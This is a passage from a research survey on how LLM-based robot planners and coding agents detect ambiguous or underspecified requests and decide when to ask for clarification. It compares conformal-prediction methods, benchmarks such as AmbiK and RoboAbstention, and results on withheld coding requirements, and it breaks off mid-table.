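Ren and colleagues solve both problems by treating a whole task as one calibration example. Each example is a sequence of scenes in which all the earlier actions were correct. The sequence's confidence is the lowest probability the model gives to a correct action at any step. If the correct actions get 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the confidence is 0.4 and the nonconformity score is 0.6. The cut-off comes from 400 such scores, and the robot applies it separately at every step.

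This works because the lowest probability in a sequence reaches the cut-off exactly when every probability in it does. The robot can therefore apply the rule one step at a time, without knowing what it will see later, and the guarantee still covers the whole task. A wrong action could lead to scenes unlike any in the calibration set, but by then the task has already failed, and the error target allows for that failure. However, the weakest step in each sequence determines its score, so the cut-off is more cautious than most steps need.

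Some steps have several acceptable actions, such as bringing either of two sodas. For these steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the acceptable action that the model ranks highest. In multi-step tasks, the guarantee holds only if the person also chooses the highest-ranked acceptable action from the list.

### How KnowNo performed

The main comparison is with Simple Set, which adds options from most to least likely until their probabilities sum to the desired success rate. This assumes that the model's confidence is accurate. Both methods ran on PaLM-2L, a Google model from 2023.

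A simulated robot arm moved blocks and bowls around a table, following instructions that were vague about the object, the number or the position. Each setting had 200 trials and a target success rate of 85%. KnowNo came closest to the target overall. It asked for help in 18% of tasks with vague object names (such as "receptacle" for a bowl), 69% with vague positions and 79% with vague numbers. At some success levels, it needed up to 24% less help than Simple Set.

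Two experiments used real robots. In one, an arm sorted toy foods onto two plates according to a simulated person's tastes. The prompt stated these tastes for only 10 of the 28 foods. In the other, a mobile robot fetched, stored and threw away things in an office kitchen. The researchers tuned Simple Set to match KnowNo's planning success in simulation, so the useful comparison is how much help each needed.

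| | Target | Plan correct | Task completed | Help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting arm: KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Sorting arm: Simple Set | none | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| Sorting arm: no help | none | 41% | 38% | none |
| Kitchen robot: KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen robot: Simple Set | none | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen robot: no help | none | 62% | 51% | none |

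Over 50 trials with the sorting arm, asking nearly doubled the share of completed tasks, but the arm finished only 8% of its trials without help. Some of its questions were unavoidable. For example, the prompt didn't mention waffles, so the planner couldn't know whether the person liked them.

The kitchen robot completed 76% of its tasks, below its target of 85%, even though its plans met the target. The guarantee covers only the choice of action, and the robot's movements succeeded about 86% of the time.

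### What the guarantee assumes and leaves out

KnowNo's guarantee also depends on an accurate text description of the scene. If the object detector confuses two things, the right option may never appear in the list. In the sorting experiment, the detector often had trouble telling toy peanut butter from a toy meat patty, so the researchers never put the two in the same scene. The person must also answer correctly. If they absent-mindedly pick the metal bowl, the robot fails in a way the calibration did not allow for.

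New scenes must resemble the calibration scenes as well. Derner objects that the guarantee does not hold in a new domain. He also cites a finding about a related technique, which uses data from one domain to correct a model's probabilities. In about a third of transfers to another domain, the correction made the probabilities worse. But the conformal rule can still perform well without the guarantee, as it did with new robots in Derner's own tests. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) tested KnowNo on 100 scenes with unfamiliar objects and instructions. The target success rate was 85%, and KnowNo reached 85% with GPT-4 Turbo and 80% with GPT-3.5, though with so few scenes the lower figure could be due to chance.

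Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee controls only the success rate, so a weak model can meet the target by asking for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM-2L with GPT-3.5 in the kitchen tasks, planning success stayed at 87% but the help rate rose from 67% to 86%. GPT-3.5 was biased towards the options labelled D and E, whatever those options were. In a similar kitchen test by Liang and colleagues, KnowNo with GPT-3.5 asked for help in 94% of all tasks and in 88.5% of those with clear instructions.

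The success rate is also an average over all tasks, so it can hide poor decisions when the robot acts without asking. In the same test with GPT-4 Turbo, KnowNo succeeded in 84.5% of tasks, almost exactly on target. But it asked in 77.5% of them, and when it didn't ask, its choice was overconfident or wrong 35% of the time. A household would probably care more about the 35% than about the average, since nobody checks the robot's choice then.

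The guarantee also treats all errors alike. Putting a soda in the wrong drawer counts as much toward the allowed error rate as putting a metal bowl in the microwave. Thresholds derived from costs, like CATWAY's, would treat the two differently. Liang and colleagues tested KnowNo on safety-critical scenes, and 64% of its prediction sets contained an unsafe option. The robot asked a person in 78% of these scenes, so safety often depended on that person noticing the danger.

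KnowNo can succeed without detecting an ambiguity. In one of Ren and colleagues' kitchen scenes, a person says "Put the soda in the drawer" when there is a Coke, a Sprite and two drawers. KnowNo's prediction set contained only one option, putting the Coke in the top drawer. The person happened to want that, so the trial counted as a success without help. Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the model's bias towards top drawers. If the person had meant the other drawer, the robot would have used the wrong one without asking. The prediction set shows how the model distributes its confidence across options, which is only indirect evidence of whether the instruction is ambiguous. KnowNo did poorly on AmbiK's harder kitchen tasks.

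### Reasoning before scoring

The guarantee holds for any model, so the way to reduce needless questions is to improve the model's scores. Introspective planning, a method from Liang and colleagues, has the model reason about the instruction before it scores the options. The researchers first collected 400 example tasks for which people had marked the valid options, and the model wrote an explanation of why each task's marked options were valid. When a new instruction arrives, the software adds the three examples with the most similar instructions to the prompt, and the model reasons about the new scene in the same way.

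The model can then either name the valid options (direct prediction) or supply probabilities for conformal prediction. The results below are for GPT-4 Turbo on 200 kitchen tasks, some of which involved safety. The conformal methods had a target of 85%.

| | Success | Help rate | Asked when the task was clear | Overconfident or wrong when not asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
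| Model lists valid options, no reasoning | 82.5% | 63.0% | 3.8% | 36.2% |
| Introspective planning, conformal | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Introspective planning, direct | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Reasoning cut KnowNo's needless questions from 51% of clear tasks to 6% while keeping the guarantee. Direct prediction, which drops conformal prediction, gave the best results. It asked no needless questions and was rarely wrong when it acted without asking. On the safety-critical scenes, only 6% of its sets contained an unsafe option, compared with 64% of KnowNo's. Its drawbacks are the 400 labelled examples, although 100 to 200 gave similar results, and about twice the spending on model calls.

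Losing the guarantee may not matter much. Direct prediction succeeded in 193 of 200 test tasks, so its true success rate on tasks of the same kind is very probably above 90%. This inference assumes, as conformal prediction does, that new tasks resemble the tested ones. However, the user can no longer choose a success rate in advance and have the robot ask as often as necessary to reach it.

That ability matters more with a weak model. With GPT-3.5, listing the valid options succeeded in 69.5% of these tasks, while KnowNo still reached 84.5% by asking almost every time. Both models are old, so these tables don't show how often a robot with a 2026 model would need to ask.

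### Removing impossible and unsafe options

Mullen and Manocha (2024) improve the scores differently. Their method, *LBAP* (originally called LAP), multiplies the model's probability for each option by a feasibility score between 0 and 1. They tried several versions of this score. The simplest is 1 if every object named in the option appears in the description of the scene, and 0 otherwise. This removes actions involving objects the model has made up. For another version, they ask the model whether the action is possible and safe in that scene, and use the probability that it answers "True".

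In the invented bowl example, suppose the feasibility score is 0.95 for the plastic bowl and 0.05 for the metal one. The plastic bowl's score becomes 0.62 × 0.95 = 0.59, and the metal bowl's becomes 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.01. If the minimum were still 0.20 (in practice, it would have to be reset for the new scores), the robot would heat the plastic bowl without asking. That would be the wrong choice if the leftovers were already in the metal bowl.

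With GPT-4, LAP asked for help less often than KnowNo at the same success rate. In the simulated table-top tasks, LAP asked 8.9% of the time and KnowNo 30.1%, with both succeeding 60% of the time. In kitchen tasks with a real mobile robot, LAP asked 42% of the time and KnowNo 63%, with both succeeding 70% of the time. The robot had no arm, so a person lifted the objects it selected.

These success rates are low for a household robot, and LAP did not set them as targets in advance. The researchers tried many thresholds for both methods and compared the methods where their success rates were equal. This is a fair test of the scores, but it does not guarantee a success rate. Running conformal prediction on LAP's scores could provide that guarantee, because its proof holds for any score.

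### Limiting the number of questions

KnowNo lets users set the error rate but not the number of questions. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) introduces RCIP, a method that lets users set both. RCIP also starts from what the person might want instead of from what the robot might do. It predicts a set of possible intentions, works out the best action for each, and asks only if the actions differ. For example, a robot sorting a carrot doesn't need to ask whether a bin is for "vegetables" or "produce", because the carrot goes in that bin either way.

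RCIP calibrates the robot by trying thousands of combinations of a confidence cut-off and a temperature, a setting that makes the model's probabilities more even or more extreme. It tests each combination on 400 calibration scenes to see whether the robot would leave out the right action too often or ask for help too often. It keeps only the combinations for which the data rule out both, with a 1% chance of a mistake in the whole procedure. Sometimes no combination passes, which means the user has asked for more accuracy and autonomy than the predictor can deliver. In tasks with several steps, the limit on how often the robot asks for help is weaker, because a wrong action can take the robot outside the calibrated scenes. The true limit for these tasks is the chosen limit plus the error rate.

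The researchers compared RCIP with KnowNo at equal error limits, 15% for navigation and 25% for sorting:

| | RCIP success | RCIP help | KnowNo success | KnowNo help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles sharing narrow hallways (simulated) | 86% | 27% | 87% | 58% |
| Moving around a person at home (simulated) | 86% | 0% | 88% | 58% |
| Sorting objects into a person's categories | 76% | 87% | 75% | 98% |
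| Sorting with two arms | 75% | 85% | 75% | 93% |

RCIP halved the number of questions in the hallways but helped much less in the two sorting tasks, which used real robots. Its 0% rate of asking in the home simulation is puzzling, because a robot that never asked and always took the predictor's top-ranked action succeeded only 61% of the time there. RCIP's advantage can't have come from asking, and may be due to the tuned temperature.

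In the hallway test, the help rate also depended on the predictor. As the researchers replaced their first predictor with better ones, RCIP's help rate fell from 27% to 4% and then to 0%, while success never dropped below 86%. RCIP assumes that the person has one of a fixed list of intentions and can explain it when asked. Like KnowNo, it does not cover failures of movement.

### Conformal planners since 2025

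Recent methods mostly keep the calibration step and change other parts of the system. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the planner to produce smaller prediction sets and reports lower help rates than the methods it was compared with. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) replaces the fixed nonconformity score with a small neural network that accounts for the scene's geometry and meaning. This method runs on a mini-computer that uses less than 30 watts.

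Other researchers apply prediction sets to different decisions. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), a robot's control system proposes several movements, and a model that handles both images and text checks descriptions of them against the task. Conformal prediction then determines which movements remain plausible. Ren and colleagues moved on to robots that explore a building to answer questions about it. According to *CovNav* (2026), the size of the prediction set determines whether the robot needs to explore further. The robot looks for information instead of asking for it, which requires nothing from the person and suits cases where the missing information is somewhere in the building.

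To decide whether to look or ask, a robot planner needs to know why the model is unsure. *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robots Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* presents CURE, which separately estimates the uncertainty due to the model's own limits and the uncertainty inherent in the task. It divides the first kind into two parts, based on how clear the task is and how familiar it is. KnowNo responds the same way to an unfamiliar object and an ambiguous sentence, although a better model might need no help with the object and would still have to ask about the sentence. However, Derner notes that CURE doesn't turn its estimate into a decision to act or ask.

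### Models that hide their probabilities

KnowNo, LAP and the conformal version of introspective planning all need the model's next-token probabilities. Derner points out that current proprietary models often don't provide them. A robot maker who wants to use such a model has to measure its confidence some other way.

One substitute is to ask the model the same question many times and count the votes for each option. Conformal prediction can use vote shares as scores, but ten votes allow only eleven different values, which can make the method useless. Suppose the right option gets no votes in 60 of 400 calibration scenes. With a 15% error target, the 341st smallest nonconformity score is then 1, which sets the minimum vote share at 0, so every option stays in every prediction set and the robot always asks.

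Ren and colleagues found a milder form of this problem when they polled PaLM-2L with 20 different prompts. Polling worked well at moderate success rates, but in some scenes none of the 20 votes went to the right option, so asking for more help eventually stopped raising the success rate. Polling also took 20 times as much computation.

Another substitute is to prompt the model for a numerical confidence score. These scores are often too high, but conformal prediction can tolerate this because it sets the cut-off from data. It can't correct for scores that are equally high for right and wrong answers. CATWAY combines both substitutes, using votes and graded scores.

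In the direct version of introspective planning, the model names the options it considers valid, so the method needs no probabilities. It was also the most accurate method in Liang and colleagues' tests. A robot maker using a closed model could adopt it and measure the success rate on a few hundred new scenes. If the rate were too low, the maker would have no cut-off to adjust and would have to improve the examples or switch to a better model.

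## Can robots tell ambiguous household requests from clear ones?

According to the tests published so far, robots mostly can't tell ambiguous household requests from clear ones. On AmbiK, planners asked for clarification of clear requests roughly as often as of ambiguous ones. In a 2026 test of six newer models, the models nearly always picked an object when several fitted the description. Neither result is conclusive, because AmbiK's published scores come from old models and the 2026 test can't show whether a robot asks too often.

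### Pairs of kitchen tasks

AmbiK contains 1,000 pairs of tasks. Each pair has a clear task and an ambiguous one, set in the same kitchen and differing by only a few words. In one kitchen with glass and ceramic mugs, the clear task is to make coffee and pour it into "a ceramic mug", and the ambiguous task is to pour it into "a mug".

Pairing the tasks isolates the effect of ambiguity, because the kitchen and the rest of the request stay the same within a pair. If a planner asks a question about "the mug" but not about "the ceramic mug", it is very probably reacting to the missing word. In a collection without pairs, a planner that asked more questions about ambiguous tasks might only be reacting to crowded kitchens or unusual requests.

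Ivanova and colleagues sorted the ambiguous tasks by what a good robot should do:

- Preferences (42% of pairs): only the person knows the answer, as with the mug, so the robot should ask.
- Common sense (42.5%): most people would know the answer, such as using the toaster to toast bread, so the robot should usually not ask.
- Safety (15.5%): the robot should usually work out the safe choice for itself, as with the microwave-safe plate.

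The kitchens contain about 23 objects on average, compared with three or four in KnowNo's scenes, and the plans average more than seven steps. Language models wrote the tasks, and three members of the team checked them, agreeing more than 95% of the time.

### What the planners did

The researchers tested five methods on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Three use conformal prediction: KnowNo, LAP, and LofreeCP, which works without token probabilities. The other two are a plain prompt that has the model name one action and label it "certain" or "uncertain", and a method that never asks for clarification.

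A perfect planner would ask about every preference task and nothing else. These are some of the actual help rates:

| | Clear | Preferences | Common sense | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo, Llama 3 8B | 52% | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| LAP, Llama 3 8B | 8% | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 22% | 18% | 27% | 19% |
| LofreeCP, Llama 3 8B | 75% | 77% | 77% | 81% |
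| LofreeCP, Llama 2 7B | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The researchers tested 14 combinations of conformal method and model. Seven never asked for clarification, and one asked almost every time. In every combination, the rate of asking was at most 2 percentage points higher for preference tasks than for clear ones.

The prediction sets also overlapped little with the true sets of alternatives, and every method's average overlap score was below 20%. Ivanova and colleagues calculated this score by dividing the number of options in both sets by the number in either. For example, if the true alternatives are the glass mug and the ceramic mug, and the prediction set contains only the glass mug, the score is 50%.

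Another measure is the share of pairs in which the ambiguous task got a larger prediction set than the clear one. According to the paper's text, every method except LofreeCP scored below 10%, but its results table lists scores of up to 40% for KnowNo and LAP and up to 44% for LofreeCP. Even the table's figures are weak evidence that the methods detect ambiguity, because the measure ignores pairs in which the clear task got the larger set. If set sizes were random, with one to four options equally likely, the ambiguous task would get the larger set in 37.5% of pairs.

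### Why the plain prompt seemed to win

The "certain or uncertain" prompt often did better than the conformal methods at naming the right action. With GPT-4, its answers contained 69% of the expected keywords on clear tasks and 33% on preference tasks, compared with 9% and 2% for KnowNo's prediction sets.

However, models given the plain prompt were bad at detecting ambiguity, which is a different task from naming the right action. They labelled the clear task "certain" and its ambiguous partner "uncertain" in at most 17% of pairs, and GPT-4 did so in only 3%. The plain prompt's recorded help rate was zero with every model, but this may be an artefact, because the researchers counted a request for help when a prediction set had more than one option, and this method produces only one.

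Some other numbers are odd too. The method that never asks also names one action, yet it scored zero for keywords even on clear tasks. KnowNo with GPT-3.5 reportedly gave the ambiguous task a larger set in 27% of pairs, but its sets never held more than one option, so this is impossible by the paper's own definitions. The same version of KnowNo worked as expected on its original kitchen tasks, where it succeeded 79% of the time against a target of 80%. The keyword scores on AmbiK are therefore a weak basis for ranking the methods, but in almost all the results, the methods failed to ask more about ambiguous tasks.

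The scoring is also flawed for safety tasks because it counts every question about them as a mistake, so a robot that never asks gets a perfect score on them.

No one appears to have published results for 2026 models on the whole of AmbiK. Derner's work on CATWAY comes closest, but it used only AmbiK's preference pairs. AmbiK's scores are best read as a record of what planners built on 2023 and 2024 models could do.

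### Sorting commands by how much the plans vary

CLARA, a 2023 method by Park and colleagues, classifies commands as clear, ambiguous or infeasible. It relies on the idea that a model's plan for a clear command should stay the same when irrelevant details of the prompt change.

1. The model plans the task 15 times. Each time, the software gives it a different selection of worked examples and shuffles the list of objects.
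2. The software measures how far apart the chosen objects are in meaning, using a model that represents words as points in space. The average distance is the uncertainty score.
3. If the score is below a threshold, the robot treats the command as clear and acts.
4. Otherwise, the model answers whether this robot could do the task at all. If it answers yes, the command counts as ambiguous and the model writes a question for the user. If it answers no, the command counts as infeasible.

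For example, a person says "pick a block" when there are red, yellow and blue blocks. If three plans each involve a different block, and the distances between the words are 2.5, 1.7 and 2.3, the score is about 2.2. If all three plans involve the red block, the score is 0.

The researchers set the threshold so that 80% of a sample of clear commands fall below it. The robot will therefore treat about one in five clear commands as unclear, and may ask about them needlessly.

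Park and colleagues tested CLARA on about 5,200 commands to cooking, cleaning and massage robots. Using InstructGPT, a model from 2022, CLARA put 71% of them in the right category, compared with 53% when the model simply chose a category. With GPT-3.5, the figures were 56% and 38%. CLARA with InstructGPT also correctly classified 16 of 18 handover tasks with a real robot.

Some of its mistakes depend on debatable labels. For the request "cook something delicious", the score fell below the threshold and the robot planned to heat bacon and bread. The researchers counted this as a failure to notice ambiguity.

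A more serious weakness is that CLARA misclassifies a command as ambiguous when the robot needs an object it hasn't found yet. It then asks the user, although the robot may only need to look around.

### Do newer models hold back?

In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested models on photographs instead of lists of objects. Their benchmark, RoboAbstention, has 1,250 images from five robotics datasets and 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. To write the instructions, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 list the objects in each image, used fixed rules to find problems such as two objects of the same type, and turned these problems into instructions with templates.

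Household instructions can have eight kinds of problem. Some name an object that is absent, and others could refer to several objects. Some depend on the user's taste, use words like "that" and "there" with nothing for them to refer to, or contradict themselves. The rest are physically impossible, need a sense the robot lacks, or assume something false, as when a user tells the robot to turn off a monitor that is already off.

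A model held back if it asked a question or declined. Another model judged this, and it agreed with human labels on 97.5% of 200 replies. The table shows how often each model held back:

| | All instructions | Object is absent | Several objects fit | Depends on taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.0% | 75.2% | 6.0% | 31.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4% | 59.4% | 2.4% | 30.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.8% | 47.7% | 3.8% | 5.0% |
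| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 16.5% | 31.7% | 1.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.9% | 10.4% | 0.0% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 9.2% | 23.2% | 1.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-5.4 never held back from acting on the 420 instructions whose descriptions fitted several objects, and the best model held back on 25. Gemini Robotics ER, which Google designed for planning robot actions, held back far more often when the instruction depended on taste. This is probably because the wording of a phrase such as "my favorite drink" shows that something is missing, whereas with "move the wooden block" the model has to notice in the picture that there are several blocks.

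*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) reports similar results on *AbstainEQA*, the benchmark it introduced for robots that answer questions about buildings. It concludes that models rely more on cues in the text than on what they see. In its tests, larger models, better prompts, reasoning and further training brought only superficial gains.

RoboAbstention also found that model size made little difference. GPT-5.4 and its two smaller versions all held back on 12% to 14% of instructions. GPT-5.4 Mini held back less with more reasoning, going from 14.2% with none to 9.8% with the most, which fits the finding by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues that models ask less as they reason more.

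Changing the prompt made a much bigger difference. Yeke and colleagues added a paragraph that allowed the robot to abstain and listed when it should. On 1,000 of the instructions, this raised the abstention rate from 18% to 91% for Gemini Robotics ER and from 15% to 88% for GPT-5.4 Mini. The low initial rates were partly due to the original prompt, which instructed the model to be "action-oriented" and to say what it would do to complete the task.

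The improvement is hard to interpret because the paragraph added to the prompt describes almost exactly the problems in the benchmark. Every instruction there also calls for holding back, so a robot that refused everything would score 100%. Showing that the new prompt improves judgment would require testing it on clear instructions too, as in AmbiK. *SG-CoT* (2026) uses a suitable measure, in which a planner scores on an ambiguous task by asking and on a clear task only by carrying out the right actions.

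In a home, it wouldn't always matter if a robot acted on an ambiguous request instead of holding back. One template can produce "pick up the red bowl" for a scene with two red bowls. If the bowls are alike, the person probably doesn't care which one the robot picks up, and asking would be more trouble than it saves.

GPT-5.4's failures also include 287 plans to search for a missing object and pick it up once found. The benchmark counts these as errors because it supplies a single photograph. A robot with a movable camera could often carry out such a plan.

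### Looking before asking

A robot can be unsure because it can't see enough or because it doesn't know what the person wants. The robot in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (Liu and Yang, 2026) treats these cases differently. A camera on its arm sends a picture to a model, Qwen3.7-Plus, which chooses to move the camera for another view, ask the user, or select an object. The model chooses again after each new view or answer.

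The researchers compared this robot with three others that could not move the camera before selecting an object. One suggested a single object at a time and asked the user to confirm it, another asked the user to choose between visible features, and the last picked an object without asking. Each method had one trial in each of nine tabletop scenes:

| | Correct object | Questions | Extra views |
|---|---|---|---|
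| Looks, then asks if necessary | 9 of 9 | 3 | 32 |
| Asks about one object at a time | 7 of 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Asks about visible features | 7 of 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Picks without asking | 2 of 9 | 0 | 0 |

In five scenes, the missing detail was on an object in the first picture, such as a letter on top of a box or text too small to read. The robot that could take extra views solved all five without asking a question. Both robots that asked also solved all five, with one question each, so the only benefit of looking in these scenes was to save the user's time. Looking could also be slow, and the robot needed 16 extra views to tell two volumes of a book apart.

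In the two scenes where the right object was outside the first picture, the robots had to look around to find it. Those with a fixed view picked the wrong object both times, even when they asked questions, because they asked only about the boxes they could see.

In the remaining two scenes, the user wanted one of three boxes of medicine and had to say which. A robot that could change its view asked a better question, because it could read the labels and offer the medicines by name. A robot with a fixed view asked whether the user meant "the object on the right with a colorful pattern", and repeated the question when the user replied with the name of the medicine.

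Nine scenes with one trial each are too few to estimate a success rate. The researchers also chose scenes where the decisive information was either visible somewhere or known to the user, and the two never conflicted. Still, the results support looking before asking the user when another view is easy to get.

### Training robots to ask

Before language models became common planners, researchers collected human conversations for robots to learn from. For *TEACh*, Padmakumar, Thomason and colleagues (2021) recorded more than 3,000 conversations between pairs of people doing chores in a simulated home. In each pair, the Commander knew the task, and the Follower moved around the home, did the work and asked questions. According to *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), the conversations averaged more than 13 utterances, and early rule-based agents for a challenge based on TEACh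 completed about 24% of the tasks.

For *DialFRED* (2022), Gao, Gao and colleagues gathered 53,000 questions and answers about household tasks and built a program to answer an agent's questions. Their agent had one part that asked questions and another that did the task. The questioner first learned from the human examples and then improved through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and receives rewards for good results. Asking the right questions raised performance significantly. *HELPER-X* (2024) points out that questions matter in DialFRED because success requires using one specific object, not just any object of the right type.

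Neither dataset can measure how well a robot recognizes ambiguity. Ivanova and colleagues note that both contain some ambiguous tasks but lack the labels needed to study them separately.

In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to explore and ask questions in the same task. A simulated robot is told "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table" in a home that may contain two red cups, a white one and two green ones. It sees only through its camera, so it has to find the cups before it can ask a useful question. It can ask yes-or-no questions about an object's appearance, location or size.

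The robot earns points for finishing the task, completing steps toward it and asking useful questions. It loses points for every step it takes and for every question beyond a set budget. A language model given full information about the simulated home determines in advance which steps and questions are useful. For example, after the user says the cup is not red, asking whether it is blue may help, but asking whether it is on the table may not.

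The researchers tested the robot in new homes, then on harder tasks that needed more questions than the training tasks did. The last column compares the number of questions the robot asked with the minimum needed, first for new homes and then for harder tasks.

| | Information | New homes | Harder tasks | Questions / minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with examples | Full text description | 96% | 95% | 2.3 / 1.9 |
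| GPT-4o with examples | Text, explored areas only | 62% | 49% | 3.2 / 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | Camera | 25% | 20% | 1.9 / 1.1 |
| Small model, imitation | Camera | 48% | 34% | 1.5 / 0.8 |
| Small model, reinforcement learning | Camera | 90% | 65% | 2.6 / 2.5 |

A model trained with reinforcement learning succeeded nearly twice as often as one that only imitated about 40,000 successful examples. The reward for useful questions was essential. When the model was rewarded only for finishing the task, it never succeeded, and when it was rewarded for steps but not questions, it succeeded 35% of the time in new homes.

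The trained robot asked about two and a half times as many questions as necessary. Ramrakhya and colleagues also used an efficiency score that penalizes this:

efficiency = success / (1 + |r − K| + i)

The efficiency score depends on whether the robot succeeds, how many relevant and irrelevant questions it asks, and the minimum number of questions the task needs. If a task needs two questions and the robot succeeds after asking two relevant ones and one irrelevant one, it scores 1/2. The trained robot averaged 63% in new homes and 32% on the harder tasks. On the harder tasks, GPT-4o scored 32% with text about explored areas and 37% with a full description but no examples, so the trained robot succeeded more often there but was no more efficient.

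Robots trained with larger question budgets succeeded more often, which would let a manufacturer offer one version that asks more questions and another that asks fewer. However, every task in this test needed at least one question, so the training rewards choosing good questions but gives the robot no practice at recognizing a request that needs none. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) describes a system that detects ambiguity before it moves, and reports results on 11 real-world tasks, with requests such as "Give me the mug" when several mugs are on the table.

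### What the tests leave out

AmbiK describes a kitchen as a list of objects, without their positions. A person who has already put the glass mug under the coffee machine has largely answered the question of which mug to use, but the list doesn't include that information. The list also makes the task easier, because it states which mug is ceramic and includes every object. In Ramrakhya and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's success rate fell by 34 percentage points in new homes when it had to explore instead of reading a full description.

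AmbiK also accepts only one reading of each ambiguous task, though its designers acknowledge that a request like "Bring me something sweet" can have several good answers. *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) presents AIDE, a system for requests of this kind. When a person says "I'm thirsty", AIDE considers which objects could serve the purpose and explores the room if it can't see a suitable one. It planned more than 80% of 400 test cases correctly. A benchmark that rewards asking would penalize a robot that helpfully handles such requests without asking.

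Remembering earlier conversation matters even more in a home. In AmbiK, "Put the cup on the kitchen table" counts as ambiguous whenever there are several cups, even though a person who had just asked for the ceramic cup would obviously mean that one. RoboAbstention also assumes no earlier conversation, so both test how a robot handles a first request from someone it doesn't know.

A question is also more useful when the robot remembers the answer. Suppose a robot picks the wrong mug half the time, the person never corrects it, and each wrong mug is as annoying as losing a minute. If asking takes a minute, it isn't worthwhile for a single morning, because it saves only half a minute on average. But if the robot remembers the answer for 30 mornings, the same question saves 15 minutes.

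Most of the evidence is also in English. *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark for Ambiguity- and Infeasibility-Aware Instruction-to-Plan Grounding* (2026) is an early attempt to test these abilities in another language.

Researchers have barely tested the strongest recent models on ambiguous household requests. *RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao et al., 2026) tested robot agents based on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 in simulated homes and scored five abilities: finding tasks, using context, handling objects, recovering from failures and coping with disturbances. In the context test, the robot receives information such as the user's preferences and has to touch the right drink or snack. This measures whether the robot can use a preference it has been given, but not whether it would ask about one it hasn't.

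## What happens when requirements are withheld from a coding agent?

Coding agents resolve fewer tasks when experimenters withhold requirements, but they recover much of the loss when they ask for the missing details. Most of the models tested so far rarely ask unless prompted to. The measured size of these effects depends on how much detail the experimenters remove and who answers the agent's questions.

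### How often real issues leave things out

Gaps are common even in issues that developers later resolved. In 2024, OpenAI had developers screen SWE-bench tasks by scoring each description from 0 to 3, with 2 and 3 meaning severely underspecified. Three developers scored each task, and one severe score was enough to flag it. This flagged 38.3% of the screened tasks, which may be far more than a typical developer would have flagged alone. If no two developers flagged the same task, each would have flagged only about 13% on average.

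The figure is much higher when minor gaps are also counted. King and Flanigan (2026), in *Dialogue-SWEBench*, cite the same screening as showing that 76% of the issues were at least somewhat underspecified.

OpenAI removed the badly underspecified issues because they made models look less able than they were. It also removed tasks whose tests might reject valid solutions, a more common complaint (61.1% of tasks). Altogether it removed 68.3% of the tasks. GPT-4o resolved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the 500 tasks in the Verified set. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the improvement didn't come only from choosing easier tasks.

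The filtering made SWE-bench a better test of programming, but it left descriptions that are more complete than what people usually type. *The 6.4pp Tax* (Vaughan, 2026) describes RealSWE, a study that compared benchmark tasks with developers' real prompts. It found that 88% of the real prompts, but only 7% of the benchmark tasks, stated just the problem, without details such as the desired behavior or the steps to reproduce a bug. When the researchers made the benchmark prompts realistic, the resolve rates of seven models fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

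Later benchmarks have the same problem. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro and listed underspecified prompts among the four main flaws.

### Shortening 500 issues on purpose

Naturally vague issues are hard to experiment on because they have no verified complete version for comparison. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore created Ambig-SWE (ICLR 2026) by removing details from the 500 complete issues in the Verified set.

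GPT-4o wrote a short summary of each issue, with instructions to convey the general problem but leave out so much detail that a coding agent could not solve it. One summary describes a method that fails when given bytes in Python 3, although a similar method handles both text and bytes. The summary omits the name of the failing method, `Header.fromstring`. On average, the summaries kept about 18% of the words in the original issue and under 9% of the names and other specific terms.

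The researchers then ran coding agents in three settings:

- Full: the agent gets the complete issue, along with the developers' discussion of it, and can't ask questions.
- Hidden: the agent gets only the summary and can't ask questions.
- Interaction: the agent gets the summary and has to question a simulated user before solving the task.

GPT-4o also simulated the user. It had the complete issue, the developers' discussion and a list of the files that needed changing. It could answer only from this material, and otherwise had to reply that it didn't have the information.

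In the interaction setting, the researchers told the agent in its prompt that the user was holding back useful details, that it must ask for them, and that it could contact the user at most three times. This part of the study therefore measures whether an agent can use the answers, not whether it would have noticed that details were missing. Qwen 3 Coder still often skipped the questions and started work, so the researchers had to add a separate phase in which it could only ask questions.

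### What the questions recovered

Every model resolved significantly more issues when it could ask questions than when it could not, but significantly fewer than when it had the complete issue. The table gives rounded resolve rates. Its minimums and ranges follow from other results in the study, such as the largest gain any model made by asking.

| | Hidden | Interaction | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
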